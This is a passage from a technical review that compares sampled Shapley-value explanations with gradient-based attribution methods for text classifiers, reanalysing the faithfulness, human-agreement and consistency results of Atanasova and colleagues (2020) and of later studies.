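Both kinds of consistency differ from the stability discussed in the previous section. The seeds in this study are training seeds, which produce different models, and the study doesn't report running the sampling twice on the same model and text. Sampling noise would tend to lower both correlations, because it adds differences between explanations that don't come from the models or the texts, but the results don't show how large this effect is.

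### Faithfulness

The table gives the area under the performance curve for BERT, with the standard deviation over the five trained models. Lower is better.

| Scores | e-SNLI | Tweets | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 56.05 ± 0.71 | 56.45 ± 2.37 | 49.26 ± 1.94 |
| Permutation sampling | 56.05 ± 0.71 | 52.99 ± 4.24 | 65.84 ± 11.8 |
| LIME | 48.14 ± 10.8 | 42.17 ± 7.89 | 59.04 ± 13.7 |
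| Occlusion | 55.24 ± 3.77 | 52.23 ± 4.29 | 69.00 ± 6.22 |
| Saliency, mean | 37.98 ± 2.18 | 39.20 ± 3.06 | 49.32 ± 9.01 |
| Saliency, L2 | 38.01 ± 2.19 | 39.29 ± 3.14 | 49.05 ± 9.16 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 56.98 ± 1.89 | 55.52 ± 2.59 | 64.47 ± 8.70 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 37.05 ± 2.29 | 37.04 ± 2.69 | 50.22 ± 8.85 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 53.43 ± 1.00 | 57.56 ± 2.60 | 67.68 ± 6.94 |
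| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 38.01 ± 2.19 | 39.26 ± 3.18 | 49.47 ± 8.89 |

The area on e-SNLI would be about 89 if masking had no effect, and about 20 if masking 10% of the tokens were enough to reduce BERT to guessing one label. Input times gradient with the L2 norm had an area of 37, so it found words that strongly affect BERT's predictions. Sampling had an area of 56, which is no better than chance.

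On tweets, the gap between sampling and input times gradient was 16 points, or about seven standard errors. Sampling beat random scores by only 3.5 points, a difference that chance could produce with five models.

Movie reviews were different, because no method in the study could find the words that BERT relied on in long reviews. Masking the words that sampling ranked highest did less damage than masking words at random, and the best gradient method scored 49.05, about the same as the 49.26 for random scores. The results also varied widely, so the 15.6-point gap between sampling and input times gradient is about 2.4 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

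Sampling also did worse than input times gradient with the L2 norm on both other architectures, by 8 to 29 points. It therefore did worse in all nine comparisons, which is the strongest evidence in the study. Comparing areas between architectures is less informative. The CNN's F1 on e-SNLI starts at 0.77 instead of 0.89, so its curve starts lower whatever the order of masking. This could help explain its lower areas on that dataset, which Atanasova and colleagues suggest may come from its simpler structure.

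The table also lists three gradient methods, but two of them should be equivalent on BERT. Guided backpropagation differs from saliency only in the backward pass through rectified units, and BERT's layers use a smoother function instead, so the two should give the same gradients. With the L2 norm, their results are identical or nearly so. With the mean, they differ widely (53.43 against 37.98 on e-SNLI), most likely because the program took absolute values for saliency before averaging. Gradients therefore succeeded on BERT with only two distinct methods, and only in versions that ignore the sign.

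### Agreement with people

Sampling did better on human agreement. Higher is better in this table.

| Scores and model | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Sampling, BERT | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.716 |
| Input times gradient (L2), BERT | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Sampling, CNN | 0.471 | 0.119 | 0.789 |
| Input times gradient (L2), CNN | 0.580 | 0.113 | 0.774 |
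| Sampling, LSTM | 0.396 | 0.086 | 0.605 |
| Input times gradient (L2), LSTM | 0.511 | 0.110 | 0.697 |

Sampling beat random scores in all nine cases but beat the gradient method in only two, both with the CNN. The random score depends on the share of words that annotators marked. They marked about half the words in a typical tweet, so even a random ranking gets 0.573 there, but they marked only about one word in fifteen in movie reviews.

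An explanation of a model that has learned nothing should agree with annotators no better than chance, so the untrained models provide an important check. On e-SNLI, sampling passed this check for every architecture, with agreement between 0.291 and 0.298. Input times gradient passed it for BERT and the CNN but not for the LSTM, where its agreement was 0.389. Its lead over sampling on the LSTM was 0.098 before training and 0.115 after, so most of that lead can't come from anything the LSTM learned. On movie reviews, training the LSTM raised the gradient's agreement only from 0.107 to 0.110. Gradients did much better on BERT, where training raised their agreement on e-SNLI from 0.254, below the random level, to 0.624.

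### Why sampling does well on confidence

Sampling had the lowest error in predicting confidence in six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, and the second lowest in the other three. For BERT, with the levels of confidence balanced, sampling had errors of 0.158 on e-SNLI, 0.120 on movie reviews and 0.169 on tweets, compared with 0.258, 0.193 and 0.252 for input times gradient with the L2 norm. On movie reviews, input times gradient did worse than random scores, which had an error of 0.160.

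Atanasova and colleagues expected this result, because sampling, LIME and occlusion all build their scores from changes in the model's confidence. For sampling, the connection is even closer, and it follows from the efficiency property. Let $\phi_j^k$ be token $j$'s score for the predicted class $k$, let $\phi_j^o$ be its score for the other class, and let $p_k$ be the model's probability for class $k$. With two classes, the number that goes into the regression is

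$$\sum_j\bigl(\phi_j^k-\phi_j^o\bigr)=2\,\bigl(p_k(\text{text})-p_k(\text{baseline})\bigr)$$

The first term on the right is twice the confidence the regression has to predict, and the second depends only on the baseline and the predicted class. With three classes, the regression gets three numbers, and one of them has the same property. If the value function uses logits, the sum is a difference in logits, which also determines the confidence when there are two classes.

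This holds for any number of orders, because the credits within each order already add up to the full change in output. A run with one order would give the regression the same sum as a run with a thousand, even though its ranking may be badly wrong. So the good result on confidence doesn't show that sampling found the right words. It does reflect a useful feature of the scores, which is that a reader can add them up to see how far the text moved the model from its baseline. This isn't possible with L2 norms of gradients.

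### The two consistency measures

The last appendix tables report both kinds of consistency. Here are the correlations (higher is better) for sampling, input times gradient with the L2 norm, and random scores.

| Model and dataset | Rationale: sampling | Gradient | Random | Dataset: sampling | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, e-SNLI | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
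| BERT, movies | 0.23 | 0.40 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| BERT, tweets | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| CNN, e-SNLI | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| CNN, movies | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| CNN, tweets | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.04 | −0.08 | 0.01 |
| LSTM, e-SNLI | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| LSTM, movies | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.23 | −0.18 | 0.04 |
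| LSTM, tweets | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The gradient method did better on rationale consistency in seven cases, though by less than 0.01 in two of them. Sampling did better on dataset consistency in six of nine cases, including all three with the LSTM. This contradicts the paper's summary, which describes sampling, LIME and occlusion as worse on every measure except confidence.

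I would not put much weight on either column, however, and the control shows why.

Random scores should have a correlation near zero, but on movie reviews with the CNN they reach 0.43 for rationale consistency. Something other than the explanations must be producing that correlation. Text length is a plausible cause, because distances between explanations may grow with the number of tokens. In the same setting, dataset consistency is −0.43 for sampling and +0.43 for the gradient method, which is hard to explain as a difference in quality. On movie reviews with BERT, both methods score below random.

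### The overall averages

The paper's main table gives the average of all the measures, each rescaled from 0 to 1. For BERT, sampling scores 0.479 on e-SNLI, 0.481 on movie reviews and 0.667 on tweets, while input times gradient with the L2 norm scores 0.796, 0.676 and 0.754. A gradient method has the best or second-best average in every combination of model and dataset. LIME has the best average in two of these combinations, BERT on e-SNLI and the CNN on tweets.

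The caption describes these figures as means of the diagnostic measures. Recalculating them from the appendix shows that they also include computation as a sixth measure, since the BERT averages come out right only that way. Computation is a good reason to prefer gradients, but it has no bearing on the quality of an explanation. Without it, the averages for BERT are:

| Scores | e-SNLI | Movie reviews | Tweets |
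|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| LIME | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Input times gradient, L2 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Random | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

In this average, sampling almost matches the best gradient method on movie reviews and tweets, partly because confidence, where sampling has a built-in advantage, counts as much as faithfulness. For someone who wants to know which words the model relied on, only the faithfulness results are relevant, and the gap there is large.

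In this comparison, the choice between the mean and the L2 norm matters more than the choice between sampling and gradients. In the published averages, sampling beats guided backpropagation with the mean in all nine combinations and input times gradient with the mean in seven. It beats saliency with the mean in only two, which is consistent with saliency probably having used absolute values. A user who averages the coordinates of input times gradient should therefore not expect the results that made gradient methods look good in this study.

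### An entry that may be a copying error

On e-SNLI with BERT, sampling and random scores have the same faithfulness entry, 56.05 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Saliency and guided backpropagation also share an entry, but they are effectively the same method on BERT. The sampled scores clearly weren't random, since their human agreement was 0.511, against 0.297 for random scores. The match could be a coincidence, but a copying error seems more likely.

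The version that Atanasova and colleagues published in November 2020 at EMNLP, a language processing conference, has the same entry as the preprint. So does Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), which reprints the study as a chapter. The overall average for sampling also matches a faithfulness of 56.05, so any mix-up must have happened before the averages were calculated.

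At least one other entry in the appendix appears to be wrong. The table gives saliency with the L2 norm a dataset consistency of 0.027 on e-SNLI with BERT, but the overall average listed for that method is correct only if the value is about 0.40. This makes a mistake in the sampling entry a little more plausible.

An error in the entry for sampling with BERT probably wouldn't change which method did better. Sampling scored 51.78 with the CNN and 51.05 with the LSTM on the same dataset, and occlusion scored 55.24 with BERT. If the correct figure for sampling with BERT is also in the fifties, it is still far behind the gradient's 37.05. But we can't conclude from this entry that sampling is exactly as bad as chance on e-SNLI.

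### Limits of the study

The most serious gap is that the study doesn't report how many orders it sampled. The figure of 25 is only a guess from the computation figures, so we can't tell whether the study tested something close to the true Shapley values or a very noisy estimate of them. Repeating the comparison with several sample sizes would show whether the area under the curve falls as the estimate improves.

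The paper also doesn't specify which class's scores set the order of masking in the deletion test, though it specifies the correct label for human agreement. The choice matters for signed scores whenever the model is wrong, because evidence for the predicted class is then evidence against the correct one. The test measures F1 against the correct labels, so masking evidence for a wrong prediction can raise performance.

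The movie results come from only 199 test reviews, so an accuracy of 86% has a standard error of about 2.5 points, although some of this error cancels when all the methods use the same reviews. BERT's input is also limited to 512 tokens, which excludes the end of a typical review, so no explanation of its prediction can include the words that annotators marked there.

The models in the study are small and old by current standards. The largest has 110 million parameters. All of them choose one label from a short list rather than generate text, so the study's ranking of methods may not carry over to large language models.

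## Later comparisons and where they disagree

Studies since 2020 disagree about whether Shapley or gradient methods are more faithful. Shapley values do better in two of them, most clearly on short texts. On long reviews, the ranking depends on the test. In several studies, the method labelled "SHAP" is not a sampled Shapley estimate.

Two measures recur in these studies. *Comprehensiveness*, a form of the deletion test, is how far the model's probability falls when the highest-scored tokens are removed, so higher is better. *Sufficiency* is how far the probability falls when only those tokens remain, so lower is better. In the running example, "not" is the top word for the class "negative". Removing it lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.04, a comprehensiveness of 0.86. Keeping only "not" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, a sufficiency of 0.30.

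### Short texts, where Shapley values came first

The clearest result for Shapley values comes from Lu and Ma (2024), in *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*. They explained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers for sentiment (SST-2), the intent behind a request (SNIPS) and the topic of newsgroup posts, and replaced removed words with padding. They also asked GPT-4 to rank the words, giving it only the text and the label. These are the results for the newsgroup posts:

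| Scores | BERT: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | RoBERTa: comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 | −0.057 | 0.839 | −0.087 |
| LIME | 0.688 | 0.136 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4's ranking | 0.585 | 0.307 | 0.575 | 0.337 |
| Attention weights | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.202 | 0.628 |
| Input times gradient | 0.268 | 0.560 | 0.232 | 0.516 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.613 | 0.224 | 0.522 |

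The negative sufficiency means the classifiers were more confident when given only the words with the highest Shapley values than when given the full text, probably because the discarded words included evidence against the class. Shapley values also came first on SST-2 and roughly tied with LIME on SNIPS.

The study kept only texts whose words the tokenizer leaves whole. These texts were very short, averaging 7 to 9 words for sentiment and intent and 24 to 29 for newsgroup posts. An exact calculation takes 128 passes for seven words but about 17 million for 24, so the newsgroup scores were almost certainly estimates. The paper's main text gives no sample size.

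The gradient methods did suspiciously badly. Removing the words GPT-4 chose did more than twice as much damage as removing the words selected using integrated gradients, even though GPT-4 had no access to the classifiers. The main text doesn't explain how each token's gradient vector was reduced to one score, but the comparison with GPT-4 required ranking words from evidence for the class to evidence against it, which can't be done with an L2 norm. Lu and Ma therefore probably tested the signed version of input times gradient, which did no better than chance on BERT in the 2020 study. Their results are good evidence for Shapley values on short texts, but weak evidence against the best gradient methods.

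The study also reports that Shapley values and LIME were more plausible, meaning closer to GPT-4's rankings. GPT-4 was a reasonable stand-in for a person, since its rankings correlated at 0.71 to 0.86 with those of one language-processing researcher. On SST-2 and SNIPS, Shapley values and LIME shared over 60% of their top four words with GPT-4. This is a small advantage over chance, since two random rankings of a seven- to nine-word sentence would share about 45 to 54%.

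### Exact values against an attention-based gradient

Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, avoided sampling error by calculating exact Shapley values for SST-2 sentences of up to 15 tokens. They also ran SHAP on these sentences, on all of SST-2, on IMDb film reviews and on AG News articles. The model was BERT, and a mask token replaced each removed token. The study also covers vision transformers, but it tested the Shapley methods only on text.

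This study's gradient methods differ from those in the 2020 study. Grad-SAM multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, sets negative gradients to zero, and adds up the results. This study's own best method uses the same products, but only for attention to each word from the classification token, which BERT uses to make its prediction. This study presents it as a Shapley method, but each word adds the same amount to every coalition, so its Shapley value is that amount. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, which makes it a gradient method for this comparison.

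Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency.

| Scores | SST-2, up to 15 tokens | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.074 / 0.267 | 0.070 / 0.279 | 0.039 / 0.302 | 0.020 / 0.296 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.169 / 0.166 | 0.152 / 0.191 | 0.115 / 0.229 | 0.086 / 0.201 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.209 / 0.137 | 0.227 / 0.153 | 0.236 / 0.208 | 0.144 / 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.216 / 0.138 | 0.219 / 0.149 | 0.178 / 0.179 | 0.163 / 0.160 |
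| Exact Shapley values | 0.215 / 0.145 | – | – | – |

On the shortest sentences, SHAP matched the exact values, so a larger sample could hardly have improved it. The classification-token method was within the margin of error of both. Eggen and colleagues conclude that methods that mask the input did best, followed by gradient-based methods. This ranking fits the averages but doesn't hold in every case.

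On IMDb, removing the gradient method's top words damaged the prediction clearly more than removing SHAP's (comprehensiveness of 0.236 against 0.178, each with a margin of about 0.002). SHAP was better at finding words that could support the prediction by themselves. It also scored higher on an F1 measure that compares the predictions before and after masking all but the top 20% of tokens (0.859 against 0.812). Each method's word scores, the model and the reviews were the same throughout, so the change in ranking must come from the tests. The description of SHAP gives no sample size, so we can't tell whether a larger one would have closed the gap in comprehensiveness.

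The study also has no results for integrated gradients or for plain gradients with an L2 norm, so it can't overturn the 2020 ranking of those methods.

### One set of reviews, four faithfulness tests

*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT. Its tool includes two methods from the Shapley family. Partition SHAP scores nested groups of tokens, so it doesn't generally give the Shapley values of single tokens. SHAP-IQ also estimates the joint effects of tokens. The paper gives no sample size for either.

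Two of the four tests are forms of the deletion test. AUC-TP masks the highest-scored tokens and tracks performance, and FAD drops them and measures how steeply performance falls. The other two are "soft" versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Instead of removing whole tokens, they randomly disturb parts of each token's representation by an amount that depends on its score. The last column shows agreement with human annotations.

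| Scores | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower) | AUC-TP (lower) | FAD (lower) | Human agreement (higher) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | **0.251** | **0.001** | 0.501 | 0.956 | 0.256 |
| Input times gradient | 0.119 | 0.014 | 0.497 | 0.939 | 0.250 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.096 | 0.013 | 0.503 | 0.905 | 0.250 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.891 | 0.245 |
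| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | **0.882** | 0.247 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | **0.488** | 0.920 | 0.249 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 | **0.290** |
| SHAP-IQ | 0.185 | 0.091 | 0.491 | 0.937 | 0.248 |

DeepLIFT is a backward-pass method that compares the activations on an input text with those on a baseline. According to the paper's text, it is the most faithful method, particularly on the soft tests. But in the table, Saliency is best on both soft tests, and DeepLIFT is best only on FAD.

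Partition SHAP agreed best with people but ranked fourth, seventh, last and seventh on the faithfulness tests. Saliency came first on two of those tests and last on FAD. AUC-TP is the test closest to the one in 2020. Its results lie within 0.03 of each other, and the table has no random control, so they give no good reason to prefer any of the eight methods on long reviews.

Saliency and guided backpropagation should use the same gradients here, as they do on BERT, but saliency has a soft comprehensiveness of 0.251 and guided backpropagation 0.096. As in the 2020 study, one program probably took absolute values and the other did not.

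### Comparisons that don't test a Shapley method's faithfulness

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of XAI Techniques for Encoder-Based Language Models* (Mersha, Yigezu and Kalita, 2025) covers the widest range of models. It explains predictions from five encoders, from TinyBERT to DeBERTa-xlarge, on IMDb reviews and tweets. The study includes SHAP, but its description of the methods omits the estimator and the sample size, and none of its four measures is a deletion test.

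Three machine-learning experts annotated 100 texts from each dataset to measure how closely each method's explanations matched human choices. SHAP scored higher than input times gradient in all ten combinations of model and dataset, and LIME scored higher than SHAP in nine. On IMDb, the scores for LIME, SHAP and input times gradient were 0.70, 0.44 and 0.07 with BERT-base, and 0.97, 0.66 and 0.31 with DeBERTa-xlarge. All three methods scored higher on the larger model. These scores are evidence about plausibility, and they may be higher for a larger model simply because it relies on words closer to the ones people choose.

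The other measures are harder to use. Robustness is the average change in a word's score after a small change to the text, so a method can look robust only because its scores are small. Consistency compares differences between explanations with differences in attention weights. The attention-based method scores a nearly perfect 0.9999 on every model, which is expected because its explanations are made of attention weights. The fourth measure, contrastivity, is how much the explanations for two classes differ, regardless of whether either is correct.

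Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, applied KernelSHAP, integrated gradients and an attention method to DistilBERT on SST-2. From inspecting the explanations, Kancharla judged integrated gradients the most stable and faithful, and SHAP noisy and sensitive to the choice of background data. However, Kancharla defines faithfulness as whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction, which is closer to plausibility. The observation that KernelSHAP varied between runs fits the measurements by Yang and colleagues, but the study adds little evidence about which method is more faithful.

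A third study, *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024), does test faithfulness, and without masking any words, but it doesn't include a Shapley sampling method. It joined sentences from different classes into a "mosaic" and explained DistilBERT's output for one class. A good explanation should give positive scores to the sentences from that class and negative scores to the others. The study measured the share of the total score that was placed correctly, which would be about 0.5 by chance. In a check with integrated gradients, explanations scored 0.91 for the trained model and 0.51 for a model with random weights.

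Integrated gradients scored 0.918 on SST-2, 0.830 on IMDb and 0.943 on tweets labelled by emotion, while LIME scored 0.902, 0.852 and 0.845. LIME was therefore competitive even though the test didn't mask words, which would have favoured it. However, the test doesn't measure whether a method found the right word within a sentence. The plain gradient and gradient times activation scored about 0.5, which is near chance. Mariotti and colleagues averaged the coordinates of the plain gradient, so its low score is consistent with the weak results of signed gradients in other comparisons.

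GradientSHAP also scored about 0.5, but this is not evidence about Shapley sampling. GradientSHAP adds noise to the input, then averages gradients at random points on the line that integrated gradients follows. With little noise and enough points, the two gradient methods should give similar scores. Their very different results suggest too much noise or a fault in the set-up.

### Retrieved documents and the models that find them

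The effect of the evaluation budget is easiest to study when there are few inputs to score. Randl and colleagues gave a language model a question and five documents, and varied how many coalitions of documents KernelSHAP and LIME could evaluate. They tested the importance scores by removing documents from most to least important, then from least to most important. The test result is the area between the two curves, which is about 0 when the importance scores are random.

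| Coalitions | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | – |
| KernelSHAP | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

With larger budgets, KernelSHAP and LIME became more faithful until they matched exact Shapley values. KernelSHAP reached 90% of that level with only ten of the 32 possible coalitions. LIME was equally faithful at every budget, so the Shapley weights brought no measurable gain here. A version of KernelSHAP that came significantly closer to the exact values was also no more faithful.

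Two methods built for attributing answers to documents, ContextCite and MIRAGE, scored 0.38 and 0.25. They were at a disadvantage because they score each document for the whole answer, while the test examined each generated token separately. This part of the study did not include a gradient method.

The same researchers compared gradients with KernelSHAP on the smaller models that retrieve the documents, using ten coalitions per unit of text.

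| Scores | DRAGON | Arctic Embed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | −0.18 |
| Input times gradient | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Attention gradient | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| LIME | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients, "unknown" token as baseline | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, padding token as baseline | 0.41 | 0.67 |

Integrated gradients came first on Arctic Embed 2 and tied for first on DRAGON, but only with a baseline the researchers had chosen because it did best on this test. With the padding token as the baseline, integrated gradients scored below KernelSHAP and LIME on both models. Simple gradient methods did far worse, and on Arctic Embed 2 the plain gradient tended to rank words in the wrong order.

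### Features inside a model

Unlike these tests, which change the input text, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) changes the model's internal state. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Researchers hope these features are easier to understand than the activations. This autoencoder has 32,768 features for the seventh layer of GPT-2 Small.

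Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a small classifier, or probe, to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from 116 of these features. They scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and input times gradient (measured from a baseline). Their SHAP program passes scores backwards through the network, so it didn't need to sample coalitions. They then increased each feature's activation in GPT-2 and measured how this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

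The size of the SHAP scores correlated at 0.279 with the size of these changes. The correlation was 0.278 for integrated gradients and a statistically insignificant 0.197 for input times gradient. None of the three methods reliably predicted the direction of a change. The methods correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.42 to 0.80.

Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between methods isn't evidence that the methods have found the real causes, since methods that share an assumption can share its errors. But the low correlations could also arise because the scores explain the probe, which was 73.5% accurate, while the test measures GPT-2. A perfect explanation of the probe could still fail the test if the probe and GPT-2 use the features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this test to find out whether the features matter to the language model itself.

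They also explained a simpler, linear probe and edited sentences in known ways. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79% of the time. When they deleted the sentiment word instead, it did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Integrated gradients did about the same on both kinds of edit.

### Rankings by budget, text length and test

The table leaves out the two studies with no quantitative test of faithfulness, and adds the 2020 study for comparison.

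| Study | What it scored | Shapley estimator and budget | Test | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | texts of 20–27 tokens on average; long reviews | permutation sampling, number of orders not reported | masking tokens | unsigned gradients ahead of sampling; none clearly better than chance on long reviews with BERT |
| Lu and Ma | texts of 7–29 words on average | Shapley values, no sample size in the main text | removing or keeping top words | Shapley values first or level with LIME; gradients well behind |
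| Eggen and colleagues | sentences of up to 15 tokens | exact | removing or keeping top tokens | Shapley values and the best attention gradient about equal |
| Eggen and colleagues | IMDb reviews | SHAP, no sample size given | removing top tokens | attention gradient ahead of SHAP |
| Eggen and colleagues | IMDb reviews | the same scores | keeping top tokens | SHAP ahead of attention gradient |
| Dhaini and colleagues | long film reviews | Partition SHAP and SHAP-IQ, no sample size given | four tests | saliency, LIME or DeepLIFT first, depending on the test |
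| Mariotti and colleagues | mosaics of two or four texts | none | locating the right sentences | integrated gradients and LIME ahead of simple gradients |
| Randl and colleagues | five documents | KernelSHAP, 10–30 coalitions | removing documents | KernelSHAP and LIME equal |
| Randl and colleagues | passages of 56 words on average | KernelSHAP, 10 coalitions per unit | masking tokens | integrated gradients slightly ahead of KernelSHAP and LIME |
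| Xie and Al-Moubayed | 116 internal features | SHAP without coalition sampling | changing activations | SHAP and integrated gradients equal |

The disagreements are more clearly tied to the choice of test than to the budget. On IMDb, the order of SHAP and the attention gradient reversed when the test changed from removing words to keeping them. On film reviews, saliency went from first to last. Differences in budget can't explain either reversal, because the attribution scores stayed the same.

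The choice of gradient method matters about as much. Shapley values had their largest lead when compared with gradients that were probably signed, and changing the baseline moved integrated gradients from below KernelSHAP to above it. A study that reports only that "gradients" won or lost leaves out much of what determines the result.

Text length alone doesn't explain the results. Shapley methods did well on short texts in the studies by Lu and Ma and by Eggen and colleagues, but sampling lost on texts of 20 to 27 tokens in 2020. A small sampling budget in 2020 could explain the difference, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this. The one study that varied the budget scored five documents rather than individual words, and 30 coalitions are nearly all of the 32 possible with five documents. Settling the question for words would require increasing the number of sampled orders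 step by step on the same texts and comparing each estimate with both signed and unsigned gradients.

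## Why a sampled estimate can lose to a gradient

A sampled Shapley estimate can do worse than a gradient in a deletion test for at least four reasons. First, the sample may be too small to rank the weaker words. Second, most coalitions are unlike any text in the model's training data. Third, Shapley values average over coalitions of every size, while the test starts from the full text. Fourth, methods differ in whether they rank words only by the size of their effect or also by its direction. More sampling helps only with the first problem.

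### Two models with known answers

In a linear model, input times gradient gives the exact Shapley values in far fewer passes than sampling. Suppose the output is $f=b+\sum_i w_i\cdot e_i$, where $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$ and $w_i$ is a vector of fixed weights. With a zero baseline, adding token $i$ to any coalition changes the output by $w_i\cdot e_i$. This is therefore the token's Shapley value, and sampling a single order is enough to find it exactly. The gradient with respect to $e_i$ is $w_i$, so input times gradient, summed over the coordinates, is also $w_i\cdot e_i$.

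Language models aren't linear, but the closer a model is to linear between the text and the baseline, the less sampling can improve on a gradient.

The opposite case is a model whose output has levelled off. An example is $f=\min(1,x_1+x_2)$ at $x_1=x_2=1$, which could represent a review that contains both "superb" and "brilliant", where either word is enough for the classifier to label it positive. A small change to either input has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Occlusion also gives zero for each word, because the other word keeps the output at 1. In a Shapley calculation, whichever word comes first gets a credit of 1 and the other gets 0, so each word's Shapley value, the average over both orders, is 0.5. One sampled order isn't enough to estimate that value here, and after 25 orders the standard error is still 0.1. Integrated gradients also give 0.5 each, because the output rises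 over the first half of the line from the baseline to the input and then stays flat.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, describe this problem as a general one, since gradients can get close to zero in a model that fits its data well. But small gradients don't always spoil a ranking. For a two-class classifier with probability $p$ and log-odds $z$,

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial e_i}=p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial e_i}$$

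At $p=0.99$, the factor $p(1-p)$ scales every token's gradient by about 0.01, so their ranking stays the same, and a deletion test uses only that ranking. Saturation does harm when it flattens the effect of some tokens more than others, which can happen inside the network.

### Noise in the sampled scores

A gradient is the same every time, provided that random features of training such as dropout are switched off. A sampled score has a standard error, which matters most for tokens whose true scores are close together. Suppose two tokens have true scores of 0.02 and 0.01, and the credits of each have a standard deviation of 0.1. If their errors are independent, the chance of ranking them the wrong way round is:

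| Orders | Standard error of each score | Chance of the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.020 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 400 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 2,500 | 0.002 | 0.02% |

A third token with a score of 0.30 would almost certainly rank above both after 25 orders. Noise therefore disrupts the ranking of weak tokens first. This should have little effect on a deletion test for a short text with one or two decisive words, and more for a long review where the evidence is spread over many words.

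Two results from 2020 suggest that noise was not the main problem in that study. Occlusion, which involves no random sampling, did about as badly as Shapley sampling with BERT on all three datasets. And on movie reviews, masking the words that sampling ranked highest hurt BERT's performance less than masking random words, whereas noise alone can't make a ranking consistently worse than random.

*Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (Lu, 2025) gives an example in which a larger sample didn't fix the ranking. A BERT classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. Lu estimated the Shapley values by filling in missing words from other texts, and varied the number of texts used to estimate each coalition's value. "Confusing" and "fun" were the most influential words at every sample size, but at most sizes "plot" and "but" were ranked differently than in the reference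 ranking. That reference did best in faithfulness tests among several rankings proposed by language-processing researchers, so it is not certain to be right. Still, if noise were the only problem, the ranks of "plot" and "but" should have settled as the sample grew.

Running the deletion test on the same texts with 5, 25, 100 and 400 sampled orders can show whether noise is the reason the estimate loses to the gradient. If it is, the estimate's result will improve quickly at first and then level off. Any gap that remains after that has another cause.

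### Coalitions unlike any real text

Sampling one order of the tokens in a 100-token text means running the model on 101 versions of the text, 85 of which have more than 15 tokens missing. According to *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023), even models that learn to fill in masked words are usually trained with only 12% or 15% of the tokens masked. They may also lose the ability to handle the mask token when they are fine-tuned for a new task on complete texts. A plain gradient avoids these unfamiliar inputs because it runs the model only on the original text.

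Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the danger with a classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. To score the importance of the word "superb", we would compare the classifier's output for that word with its output for a mask token. The training data for this task contained no mask tokens, so the output for one depends largely on the starting weights, the random seed and other training settings. The score therefore depends on them too. Hase and colleagues accept that removing the word caused the change in output, but they object that people expect a score to reflect what the model learned from its data, and part of this score reflects arbitrary details of the training setup.

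They also measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on SNLI (sentence pairs) and SST-2 (film reviews), using ten seeds for each, then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and recorded the drop in accuracy. For a given set of removed tokens, they attributed any difference in this drop between replacements to how unnatural the texts were for the model.

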